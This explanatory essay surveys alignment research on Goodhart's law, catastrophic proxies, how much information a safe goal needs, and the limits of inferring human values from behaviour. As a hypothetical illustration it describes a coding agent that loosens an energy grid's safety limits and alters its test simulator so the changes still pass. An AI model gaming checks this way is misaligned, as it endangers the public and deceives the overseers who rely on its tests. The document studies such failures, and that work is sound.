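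Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. λ sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour, so a smaller λ means more optimisation pressure. The following results come from this formula at several values of λ.

| λ | Share of rare answers | Average reward | Average quality |
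|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Moderate training mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones, because the reward gap between them is large. Once the mediocre answers are gone, training can raise the reward further only by replacing good answers with the rare bad one that scores higher. Raising the average reward from 0.620 to 0.640 more than halves the quality.

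This kind of training can only reweight answers the model could already give, so if the rare answer had started with a probability of exactly zero, it would have stayed at zero. The harm an error does therefore depends on how extensive the search is. Someone who sampled answers from the original model and kept the one with the highest reward would have an even chance of getting the rare answer after about 35 samples. If only one answer in a million were like this, an even chance would require about 700,000 samples.

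### Why the tails matter

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the general case by writing the measure as

M = G + ξ,

where G is the true goal and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy between the two. They begin by assuming that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. An option with a very high M must have a high G, a high ξ or both. Which is more likely depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare.

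Suppose the goal, G, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. To reach the same score as a good option with G = 0.9, a poor option with G = 0.1 needs a discrepancy that is 0.8 larger. The result depends on how much rarer that larger discrepancy is.

If discrepancies follow a normal distribution, the extra 0.8 becomes increasingly unlikely as the score rises. Almost every option with a very high score is therefore good, and the goal approaches its maximum.

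With an exponential distribution, the larger discrepancy is rarer by the same factor at every high score. Past a certain point, a higher score therefore gives no more information about the goal, and the goal's average value levels off.

A power-law distribution has a heavier tail, so enormous discrepancies are uncommon but not vanishingly rare. If its density is proportional to 1/x^3.5, for example, a discrepancy of 1.9 is nearly seven times rarer than one of 1.1, so a score of 2 is good evidence for the better option. But a discrepancy of 49.9 is only about 5% rarer than one of 49.1, so a score of 50 is almost no evidence. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that as selection gets stronger, the average value of the goal first rises, then falls back to what it would be with no selection.

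In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Adrien Majka and El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi sort the possible outcomes into four forms.

| Form | What happens as selection on the measure gets stronger |
|---|---|
| None | The measure stays informative, and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation among top-scoring options disappears, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
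| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

The two papers use the word "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang apply it whenever the correlation among top-scoring options turns negative, so that further selection lowers the goal. This includes the power-law case, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call weak because the goal falls only to its average. The difference affects how alarming the result is, because with an independent discrepancy and a bounded goal, even extreme selection wastes the effort but leaves people no worse off than a random choice would.

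A high correlation ρ between the measure and the goal offers less protection than one might expect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when the discrepancies between the two are heavy-tailed, selecting a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. This threshold is roughly the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of about 0.99995.

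This is a rough rule, and some cases are much more forgiving. If the goal's tail is sufficiently heavier than the discrepancy's, the measure becomes an excellent guide to the goal at high scores. Even when the discrepancy had the heavier tail, in one calculation selection caused harm only when it kept about the top one in four million.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that heavy tails arise when a system changes the environment it works in. They simulated recommendation algorithms for a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the algorithm has already shown. The measure used to choose among the algorithms underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 candidates, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The best candidate scored 56,539 on the true goal, but the one with the highest measured score achieved only 986. They call the simulation suggestive rather than compelling, but it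 shows how a test on fixed data could miss a problem that appears only when people use the system.

### When the errors depend on the goal

In practice, the discrepancy may well depend on the goal. For example, dangerous actions may be the ones that human raters find hardest to judge. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but has a heavier tail where the goal is worse. Checking the average and variance would not reveal the danger. As selection gets stronger, the highest scores come increasingly from terrible options, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

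Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that even when the goal and the discrepancy are dependent, the outcome stays benign if they follow a joint normal distribution and the goal varies more than the discrepancy. The dependence then changes only how much of a high score comes from the goal. For instance, if the goal has a variance of 1 and the discrepancy a variance of 0.25, about 80% of a very high score comes from the goal when the two are independent, about 71% when their covariance is 0.25, and 100% when it is −0.25.

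They also give an example where the result is strong in their sense. Large discrepancies occur mainly when the goal is close to zero, its lowest possible value, so selecting for the measure drives the goal towards zero. Surprisingly, a lighter tail makes this happen faster. If m is the minimum score an option must reach, the expected goal shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b − 1), where a larger b means a lighter tail. Raising the minimum tenfold cuts the expected goal by a factor of 100 when b is 3, and by a factor of 10,000 when b is 5. A heavy tail alone is therefore not a reliable sign of danger, because it also matters which options have the large errors.

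### One wrong value is enough

Cross and colleagues, who proved the theorem about trade-off proxies with wrongly weighted features, also ask how closely a proxy must match true utility to rule out disaster. They call a proxy catastrophic if it always drives true utility to its lowest level among the possible states as optimisation pressure grows without limit.

They start with a finite number of states, each with a value from 0 to 1. Their example is a railway junction where two trains approach two switches, and an AI system decides whether each train goes straight or turns. Turning slows a train down, and if both trains turn, they crash.

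| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The system is right about three of the four outcomes, yet under strong optimisation it will choose the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state as perfect, any error tolerance that allows even one wrong value also allows a catastrophic proxy. To rule this out at the junction, designers would have to guarantee an error rate below one in four. With 20 two-way switches, which have more than a million combinations, the rate would have to be below one in a million.

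The accuracy requirement is looser when people consider many states perfect. As long as true utility takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy must then undervalue every perfect state as well as overvalue a terrible one. If 10 out of 100 states are perfect, for instance, a proxy needs at least 11 errors to be catastrophic.

The result is worse for continuous worlds, where a state is a point in a space with any number of dimensions and values change smoothly from one state to the next. Designers test the proxy on randomly drawn states and require it to be within some tolerance of true utility almost all the time. Cross and colleagues prove that however small the tolerance and the permitted failure rate are, some catastrophic proxy meets the requirement.

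One way to construct a proxy that fails under strong optimisation is to copy true utility and add a thin spike at the worst state, raising its value from 0 to 1. After some small adjustments, the top of the spike is the proxy's highest point. The spike can be so thin that random tests almost never land on it, but strong enough optimisation always ends up there.

A spike can escape testing without being narrow in every direction. In a world with ten dimensions, a region covering a tenth of the range in each takes up only one ten-billionth of the space. Testing the worst state directly rules out a proxy that leads to exactly that state, but not one that leads to a state almost as bad.

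### How likely are bad proxies?

Like the result about trade-off proxies, these theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training produces them. Cross and colleagues say that their spike is not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. There is evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple functions, and a spike seems to add complexity. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and the right choice of language can make any given function as probable or improbable as one likes.

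Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that learned values may be close enough. People's values differ, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how they reflected, so human values cover a region rather than a point. An AI system whose values fell within that region need not be worse than a future decided by other people. A system's values can be nearer to or further from the target, and more training data should bring them nearer. Grace doesn't know of any slight difference in values that would be catastrophic, and questions whether valuing satisfaction a little too much relative to joy would be.

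Grace adds that a system's values need not match people's if its incentives keep it in line. Most people with bad intentions behave tolerably because it is in their interest, although she expects incentives to work less well on more capable systems. Laws and social pressure already restrain many people and companies whose aims conflict with everyone else's. The outcome then depends on how fast people can correct AI systems compared with how fast the systems gain influence. She makes an exception for a system that only pretends to share its designers' values, because its real values could be arbitrarily far from theirs.

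Her main evidence that learned values would be close is again the comparison with computer-generated faces. One of the faces she had seen was "neon green goo". A generator that draws faces at random will rarely produce it, but a search for the highest-scoring face would return it every time if a flawed measure gave it the top score. *Embedded Agency* notes that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, but that optimising too hard takes a system away from what is typical. A small average error is therefore weak evidence of safety under strong optimisation, as Gans's example also shows.

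This reply assumes that the system maximises its learned values. Grace doubts that the most useful systems will. She imagines a system, made of a huge number of learned responses, that reliably tidies a house without searching for strange new ways to make it tidy. Such a system could have a spike in its values and never reach it.

The reply also assumes that learned values contain high-scoring exceptions. A commenter on Arbital's page cites adversarial examples, which are inputs adjusted to make a neural network give a wrong answer. These show that a network can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still have errors that a deliberate search can find. The same commenter suspects that optimising a friend's values by mistake would do less harm, because two people have learned similar concepts and only weigh them differently. If so, the harm from optimising an AI's learned values depends largely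 on whether the AI learns concepts as robust as human ones.

Maier and colleagues argue that designers should treat the strong form as a plausible default for general-purpose AI. A proxy for complex human preferences leaves many things unconstrained, and the discrepancy can grow along any of them. Because nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can work out the tail of the discrepancy or predict where further optimisation will start to do harm. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions.

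Their argument supports caution better than the default, because not knowing how heavy a tail is gives no evidence that it is heavy. Many small, independent errors tend to add up to roughly a normal distribution, one of the milder cases, while errors that reinforce themselves, as in the recommendation example, can produce much larger extremes. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) adds that the papers on Goodhart's law it discusses, including Manheim and Garrabrant's, do not directly address which models would be informative about extinction. For a particular system, people can learn more by judging the highest-scoring outputs than a random sample, which would probably miss a rare exception.

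## How much a designer would have to specify

Cross and colleagues proved that bad proxies exist, but not that they are common. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that if a system is very capable, virtually any fixed goal that scores outcomes would lead to catastrophe, because a safe one would have to contain more information about people's values than a designer could supply. They prove a minimum for that information. Whether a designer could supply that much depends on how much structure people's values have, and on two quantities that the paper estimates only informally.

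### Goals that score outcomes

Marklund and colleagues call a goal deontological if it scores a system's actions, as when developers train the system to imitate people, and consequentialist if it scores only the results. With a consequentialist goal, a designer could reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. But because the designer doesn't specify the method, the system might use a harmful one that nobody thought to rule out.

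In the model, the designer's true utility gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. An outcome is a whole history, which for a coding agent at a company would include every future request, all the incoming data and all the test logs. The designer supplies a proxy for this utility, written by hand or learned from human choices. The agent then learns how its environment works and adopts the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected proxy score. The designer has to fix the proxy before learning which outcomes will be attainable, and cannot revise it afterwards.

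Many real systems stop learning once developers release them, and do not explicitly maximise anything while in use. Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when such systems are safe.

### Catastrophe through competence

Cross and colleagues use the worst possible state as their standard for a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues think this standard suits a malicious system better than a misaligned one, and they use two milder reference points instead.

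One value is the best that an uninformed policy can achieve, meaning a policy with no information about the environment or people's values. An example is an untrained neural network choosing a robot's movements. The robot will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless, so this value is roughly that of the world before anyone deployed the system.

The other is the best that a fully capable agent can achieve when it pursues an uninformed goal, such as the output of an untrained reward model. A superintelligent robot with such a goal would rearrange the world to suit it, possibly into something unrecognisable.

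Performance is catastrophic if expected true utility falls below a threshold, which can be set anywhere between these two values. If the threshold is at the top of that range, even a result slightly worse than the uninformed policy's counts as catastrophic, so how bad a "catastrophe" is depends on the threshold chosen.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the role of competence with a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If the agent acted at random, it would struggle even to get a change accepted. Suppose instead that it is highly capable and its goal is to reduce outages while passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. This puts the grid at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.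 The designer could rule out this trick after noticing it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

The theorem assumes the gap between the two reference points, so it does not prove that incompetence is safe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, a later paper by the same researchers, points out that random actions could do great damage in some environments. It also abandons measuring catastrophe by what a capable agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, because that depends on non-obvious facts about the environment.

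Their replacement definition compares the value of deploying no agent with the value of a very simple sequence of states unrelated to people's preferences. Their example is Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. If a player has spent years building a city, the simple sequence might be a world of random blocks, or of nothing but air. Losing the city would be a catastrophe, though still better than getting a city the player detests. The new definition also allows for degrees of catastrophe. A result halfway between the two values is 0.5-catastrophic, while a robot knocking over a vase barely counts as catastrophic. The theorem about information uses the earlier definition.

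### The minimum amount of information

The theorem concerns how many bits of information the proxy contains about true utility. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a safe goal needs a million bits, the designer's instructions must be at least about a million bits long, whatever form they take.

Let t be the safety threshold, b the baseline that an uninformed goal achieves, and p the attainability. The theorem states that expected true utility can reach t only if

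information ≥ D / p,

where

D = t log₂(t / b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t) / (1 − b)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are. Here it is the information needed to raise performance from b to t. It grows as good outcomes become rarer, because picking one out takes more information. In the general theorem, b is the average result of pursuing the best uninformed goal plus half its standard deviation.

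An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent trying to produce it would succeed, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The formula uses the highest attainability of any outcome.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the baseline is 0.01 and the attainability is one in a million. Then D is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.99), or about 2.33 bits. Dividing D by the attainability gives about 2.3 million bits.

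Marklund and colleagues analyse a simple case that shows why the two factors multiply. One outcome in a hundred is good, and the rest are bad. The outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The agent will bring about the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score.

The designer doesn't know which group of outcomes will come up, so the goal needs a fallback for each one. On average across the groups, the outcome the goal ranks highest must have an even chance of being good. Guessing would give a chance of one in a hundred, and raising that to an even chance takes about 2.33 bits of information per group. The groups are unrelated, so information about one doesn't help with another, and the total for a million groups is about 2.33 million bits.

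The factor of a million therefore comes from having to decide in advance. If the designer learned which group was attainable before giving any instructions, the minimum would be only 2.33 bits. This is one reason Marklund and colleagues consider continually updating the goal a promising alternative.

A goal can contain enough information about people's values and still be unsafe, as a goal that exactly reversed those values would be. The theorem also concerns average performance, so a designer with a poorly informed goal could still get a good result by luck.

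### Is that out of reach?

A total of 2.3 million bits is modest, at about 290 kilobytes, or roughly the plain text of a short novel. One choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so a designer relying on comparisons alone would need at least 2.3 million of them. If 40 contractors, the number who worked on InstructGPT, each made one comparison a minute for eight hours a day, they would finish in about 120 working days. Real comparisons supply less than one bit each, because many answers are predictable or mistaken, but the task would still be feasible for a large company. A reward model built from a language model also starts with whatever the language model learned about what people want from its training text.

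Marklund and colleagues reach a very different conclusion because they put far larger numbers into the formula. For the coding agent, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take "terabytes" and that the list of fallbacks might need millions or billions of outcomes. They offer both figures as rough illustrations and derive neither from data. Even a million outcomes at one terabyte each would come to more than three trillion times 290 kilobytes.

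It takes terabytes to write down one complete outcome, but D depends on how much information it takes to pick out any safe outcome, which is very little if safe outcomes are common. Lowering the baseline in the example from 0.01 to one in a trillion raises D only from 2.33 to about 19 bits. For D to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would have to be about 1 in 2^(16 trillion).

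Such a tiny number isn't absurd, since nearly all possible terabytes of data are noise. But people are indifferent to most of the details in a long history. The world in the Minecraft example has a billion cells, each holding one of 440 kinds of block, so a full description takes about 1.1 gigabytes. If a player cared about only one cell in a thousand, and demanded exactly the right block in each of those, about 1.1 megabytes would be enough to identify an acceptable world. A player happy with many different cities would need even less.

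The number of fallbacks is just as uncertain and could be far too low. An agent cannot control exactly what thousands of users will type over several years, so its chance of producing one exact history must be much smaller than one in a billion. But if some outcome were attainable half the time, the minimum in the example would fall below five bits. The minimum depends on how finely one divides the future into outcomes and on whether people's values are unrelated across those divisions.

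### If similar outcomes have similar values

The theorem assumes that each outcome's value is independent of every other's. An agent that learned one future is terrible could therefore infer nothing about the value of a future that differs by a single keystroke. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and partly relax the assumption by grouping outcomes into known clusters. All outcomes in a cluster have the same value, and values are independent between clusters. An agent can then generalise perfectly within a cluster but not at all beyond it.

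The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the chance of attaining any outcome in a cluster. They argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. Suppose the outcomes in a cluster are always attainable together or not at all, and each policy leads to one outcome with certainty. Then a cluster is no easier to attain than a single outcome, so the minimum stays at 2.3 million bits however large the clusters are.

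The argument depends on that last assumption. The next table uses the same numbers as the example, except that each outcome in a cluster independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable.

| Outcomes in each cluster | Chance that at least one is attainable | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.3 million bits |
| 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | About 2,330 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 3.7 bits |

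The truth is presumably somewhere between the two assumptions. Two histories that differ only in the order of some log entries may depend on different accidents of timing, while all histories in which a company prospers may depend on the same economy. Because the amount a designer would have to specify can range from a few bits to millions, the relaxed theorem does not establish whether generalisation makes the problem manageable.

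The theorem also assumes that people's values are unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* gives a reason to doubt this. People evolved to need oxygen on a planet that has it, and they have spent their history improving their surroundings. Good outcomes may therefore be attainable more often than they would be by chance.

### If values follow from other values

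Human values are also connected in ways that clusters don't capture. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that people value many things only because of what they expect those things to lead to. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because the cousin surely values other things, such as staying healthy.

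De Font-Reaulx represents such inferences by adding the value a person places on an outcome for its own sake to the difference they believe it makes to everything else they value. Suppose Miriam rates having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that vaccination would cut her risk from 15% to 5%. If she doesn't value being vaccinated for its own sake, it is worth 10 to her, though it would be worth nothing if she believed she was immune. An AI system that knew how she felt about flu and what she believed about vaccines could work this out without seeing her choose.

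The same reasoning applies to events that have never happened. Spotify can predict which unfamiliar bands someone will like because it has data on millions of listeners, but no such data exist for an unprecedented disaster. People can still predict that others would want to avoid one, because they know it would destroy things those others care about.

This kind of structure could make the minimum irrelevant. If someone's values for every possible outcome followed from 1,000 basic values and beliefs, each taking 20 bits to describe, 20,000 bits would determine all those values exactly. That is less than a hundredth of the 2.3 million bits in the example, and it would not grow with the number of outcomes or fallbacks.

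De Font-Reaulx's examples are better evidence that values are predictable than that an AI system would predict them well enough. The scorpion and vaccine examples are easy because nearly everyone agrees about health. A system would still have to learn what people value for its own sake, and a mistake there would carry over to everything it inferred from those values. Its predictions would also have to hold for the strange outcomes that strong optimisation produces. He leaves unresolved what a system should do when someone's values rest on a false belief, as when a person smokes only because they think it is harmless.

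Even so, complete independence is the theorem's least plausible assumption, and the alarming figures depend on near-complete independence. The theorem is stronger evidence that a safe goal has to generalise than that nobody could specify one.

### The Goldilocks theorem

Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, that a poorly informed goal can be useful if the agent does not pursue it too hard. For any limit on information, however small, some proxy within the limit, pursued with some level of optimisation pressure, lets the agent do better on average than the best uninformed policy.

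The agent starts with an even mix of the best uninformed policies. It then chooses a new mix that maximises

λ × (expected proxy score) − (divergence from the starting mix).

The divergence is again the Kullback–Leibler measure, and it penalises the agent for moving away from its starting point. λ sets the weight of the score relative to that penalty. When λ is zero, the agent stays at its starting point, and as λ grows, it comes closer to maximising the proxy alone. This is the reverse of λ in Gans's example, where a smaller value meant more pressure.

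The proof uses a proxy made of a small fraction of true utility plus random noise unrelated to it. When λ is very small, the agent shifts slightly towards policies that score higher on the proxy. The noise pushes it towards worse policies as often as towards better ones, so its effects cancel on average, while the small fraction of true utility always pushes it towards better ones. The proof's only other requirement is that some of the starting policies may be better than others, since otherwise the agent would gain nothing by choosing between them.

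The guaranteed gain can be very small. Suppose one starting policy is worth 0.4 and another is worth 0.6, but nobody knows which is which. An even mix of the two is worth 0.5. If the proxy is one tenth of true utility plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, then setting λ to 0.1 raises the expected value to about 0.5001.

The theorem also does not apply to every proxy. A goal that reversed people's values would make things worse at any λ above zero, and one whose errors systematically favoured bad policies could do the same. Even with a suitable proxy, a designer cannot learn from the theorem which λ to choose or how much pressure would be too much. Developers already limit pressure by keeping a model close to its original behaviour or by stopping training early, but they have to find the right amount by testing.

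## Why values cannot simply be read from behaviour

If nobody can write down enough about what people value, a system might learn the rest by watching what people do. People infer each other's wants this way all the time. But a choice depends on both what someone wants and how well they choose, and an observer sees only the choice.

### How a system infers wants

*Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) uses the term "value inference" for learning values from observed behaviour. This often involves inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward that would explain the behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward and searches for behaviour that earns it.

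The system records someone's choices and assumes a model of how that person turns wants into choices. It then looks for the wants that best explain those choices under that model. Once it has them, it can, unlike a system that only copies the behaviour, pursue them in unfamiliar situations, and perhaps more skilfully than the person could.

In the simplest model, people always choose what is best for them. Another model, called noisy rationality, allows for mistakes by making the probability of choosing an option proportional to e^v, where v is its value to the person. If someone picks tea over coffee on three days out of four, the model implies that they value tea more by ln 3, or about 1.1. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model used for reward models.

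Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a system could infer without such a model. They describe a person as a reward combined with a "planner", which is everything that turns the reward into actions, including the person's biases. The observer sees only the actions, and different pairs of reward and planner can produce the same actions, just as different pairs of numbers can multiply to 12.

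### One choice with several explanations

In one of the paper's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has very strong cards, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing confidently. Alice can fold, giving up the hand, or call, matching his bet and comparing cards. She calls. The table gives three explanations for her call, with a score for how much she wants each option.

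| Explanation | Score for calling | Score for folding | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, and wants to win money | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest score |
| Anti-rational, and wants to lose money | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest score |
| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Calls regardless of the scores |

All three predict that she calls, but a helpful system should help her win in the first case and lose in the second. In the third, nothing it does matters to her.

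Watching Alice for longer would not reveal what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even if an observer knew what she would do in every possible situation, any reward would still fit her behaviour, given a suitable planner. They also apply an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the system then does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward that fits her behaviour.

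Besides the absurd-sounding possibility that Alice is anti-rational, the paper offers a more ordinary one. Alice may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, and she may think from his confidence that he has the tens. Calling is then a sensible way to lose. An observer could test this by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but the test requires assuming that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

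### Why simplicity does not pick the right explanation

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that favouring simpler explanations makes it even harder to infer values from behaviour.

1. Any explanation that fits must reproduce the person's behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
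2. The contrived explanations come close to that minimum. One takes the program for the behaviour and adds a rule that gives a score of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.
3. The explanation that people would recognise as correct also has to include which choices were mistakes and how large each mistake was. That takes extra information, so its program is longer.

Choosing the simplest explanation therefore leads to one in which the person never makes a mistake, or one in which they want nothing. It also fails to separate the correct explanation from one that reverses both what the person wants and how they choose, because the reversal adds almost nothing to the program.

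The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing to how irregular human errors are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of what people want would need to capture such details. The result also depends on the programming language, as claims about simplicity generally do.

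### What it costs to escape the problem

People fairly often agree about what others want and when others are being foolish. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. An AI system also needs some of these assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions". They survey the options and find that each has drawbacks.

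Noisy rationality excludes the anti-rational Alice, because it assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones. But it treats every mistake as random, and many mistakes are systematic. Suppose someone sincerely wants to be in bed by eleven but stays up late on nine nights out of ten. A system using this model would infer that they value staying up more than going to bed on time, by ln 9, or about 2.2, and more nights of data would only make it more confident in that wrong conclusion.

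Other researchers build particular biases into the model, such as short-sighted planning or giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and infer a person's biases together with what the person wants. This could handle the late nights. But psychologists have described hundreds of biases, and the system will misread behaviour caused by any that the designer leaves out. The designer also has to decide what counts as a bias, and people disagree about that. When psychologists studied a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

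A system can also learn how people choose. One approach starts with a model of noisy rationality and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic errors, which works only if people are close enough to rational to begin with. Another trains the model on example cases, but requires that someone already knows what the person in each case wants. Observing Alice's brain might reveal whether she is calculating her odds of winning or studying Bob's mood, but only if the observer knows what the activity represents.

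Large language models may have absorbed many of these shared assumptions from human writing, which is full of people explaining each other's motives and mistakes. That would make the mirror-image Alice an unlikely conclusion in practice. But treating what people write as an honest and competent account of their motives is also an assumption. The theorem therefore allows useful inference from the data, but rules out inference without assumptions.

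### Preferences are not the same as values

*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026), a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, questions whether satisfying a person's preferences would serve their values, even if a system had identified those preferences correctly. Following *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Li calls the view that it would "preferentist", and finds that most current methods, including training from human feedback, rely on it.

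The brief distinguishes revealed preferences, which people show in their choices, from ideal preferences, which they would have if they were rational and informed. The two can differ because people are misinformed or because they adapt to what is available. A girl in a village without a school may never ask for an education, and a system that learned from her requests would infer that she did not want one.

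People's actions also differ from their stated preferences, sometimes because circumstances leave them little choice. In two experiments that Li cites, about half of the participants made choices that did not fit standard models of rational preference.

Aiming at ideal preferences would avoid some of these errors, but nobody can observe ideal preferences. To infer them, a system would need to know which choices were irrational or uninformed, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that behaviour does not supply this information.

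Individual preferences can also be the wrong thing to measure. In Li's example of a hospital, nurses may focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, while doctors may focus on diagnosis and treatment. Both work under principles such as patient autonomy and justice, but pooling their preferences could hide the differences between their roles. Li suggests building systems for particular settings, with norms that suit each one, instead of aligning a single system with everyone's preferences.

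### Options that are on a par

A reward model gives every option a single score. This works only if, for any two options, one is better or they are equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that many pairs of options fit neither description.

In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) imagines someone who tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and judges that neither tastes better. If they were equally good, a small improvement to the pie would make it better than the sorbet. But when whipped cream improves the pie, the person may still judge that neither dessert tastes better, so the plain pie and the sorbet were not equally good. No set of scores can represent these judgements, because the sorbet's score would have to equal both the plain pie's and the improved pie's, which differ.

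Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal. She distinguishes parity from having no common unit of value, because goods without one can still be easy to rank. For example, nobody can say how many apple pies a lifetime achievement is worth, but it is clearly worth more than one.

Chang rejects the objection that the person is unsure which dessert is better, arguing that people have authority over how things taste to them. She adds that if the cream is too slight an improvement to notice, one can add more. Other philosophers, including John Broome, think hard choices arise because "better" is vague. Chang objects that vagueness could always be settled arbitrarily, but that choosing between two careers calls for more than tossing a coin.

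In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes designing machines to recognise hard choices and bring people in to make them. She thinks a person can then commit to one option, and that the commitment creates a new reason for choosing it. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she contrasts this with drifting into an option, as people sometimes drift into relationships.

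Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* gives the example of a recruitment system that finds a hard choice between candidates and refers it to the hiring committee. The committee decides which qualities matter most, and its answer changes how the system judges later candidates. The project lasted one year and used toy models, so it is evidence that people can build such systems, but not that they work at scale.

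In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), the interviewer suggested that a system without this ability would go wrong only in hard cases. Chang answered with the example of well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, city and spouse. None of the choices need be bad, but the child ends up as the person the parents wanted. This is a real loss, but it differs from the catastrophes a bad proxy might cause, since by Chang's own account either option in a hard case is reasonable.

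Hard choices are also difficult to detect from behaviour. Someone who takes the sorbet over the pie half the time may find the desserts on a par, be indifferent between them or choose carelessly. Adding cream to the pie only partly distinguishes these cases. An indifferent person should switch to the pie, but someone who finds the desserts on a par or chooses carelessly might still take the sorbet.

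### Thin and thick description

In *Culture in the Code*, the anthropologist Schmer-Galunder (2026) questions whether anyone can infer values from behaviour and turn them into numbers, and whether those numbers would capture what matters. She also doubts that values are suitable targets for optimisation. Her argument relies on a distinction between thin and thick description. A thin description of a wink records an eyelid closing, while a thick one includes the intention and social setting that distinguish the wink from a twitch or a parody of someone else's wink.

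Her main example is Clifford Geertz's study of cockfights in Bali. Two owners bet equal amounts at even odds, although one bird is visibly weaker, and a man may stake a large part of his annual income on the fight. This is an irrational way to make money, but Geertz found that the bets were about social allegiance and saving face. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the same bet fits both a poor planner who wants money and a good planner who wants standing among his neighbours.

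The example is strong evidence against inferring values from betting records, but weaker evidence against inferring them from observation in general. Geertz also worked from what he saw and heard, which was far more than betting records contain. Anthropologists typically spend one to three years living in a community, which Schmer-Galunder admits is impractical as a method for AI.

In Marcel Mauss's account, someone who receives a gift has to give something back, but not immediately. An immediate return would turn the gift into a payment, and the delay is part of what creates a relationship between the two people. In a record of goods changing hands, a prompt return would look like the same exchange completed more efficiently. A designer could add the delay to the model only if they already knew that it mattered.

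Schmer-Galunder supports the claim that numbers miss what matters with the political scientist James Scott's account of German forestry. In the eighteenth century, foresters began planting timber trees at regular intervals and clearing the undergrowth. Timber production and revenue rose, and the method became a world standard for the next century. But the cleared plants had fed the soil and sheltered birds and insects. Without them, the forests became more vulnerable to storms and disease, and eventually began to die. The damage took generations to appear, so the method would have looked successful in a trial lasting ten or twenty years.

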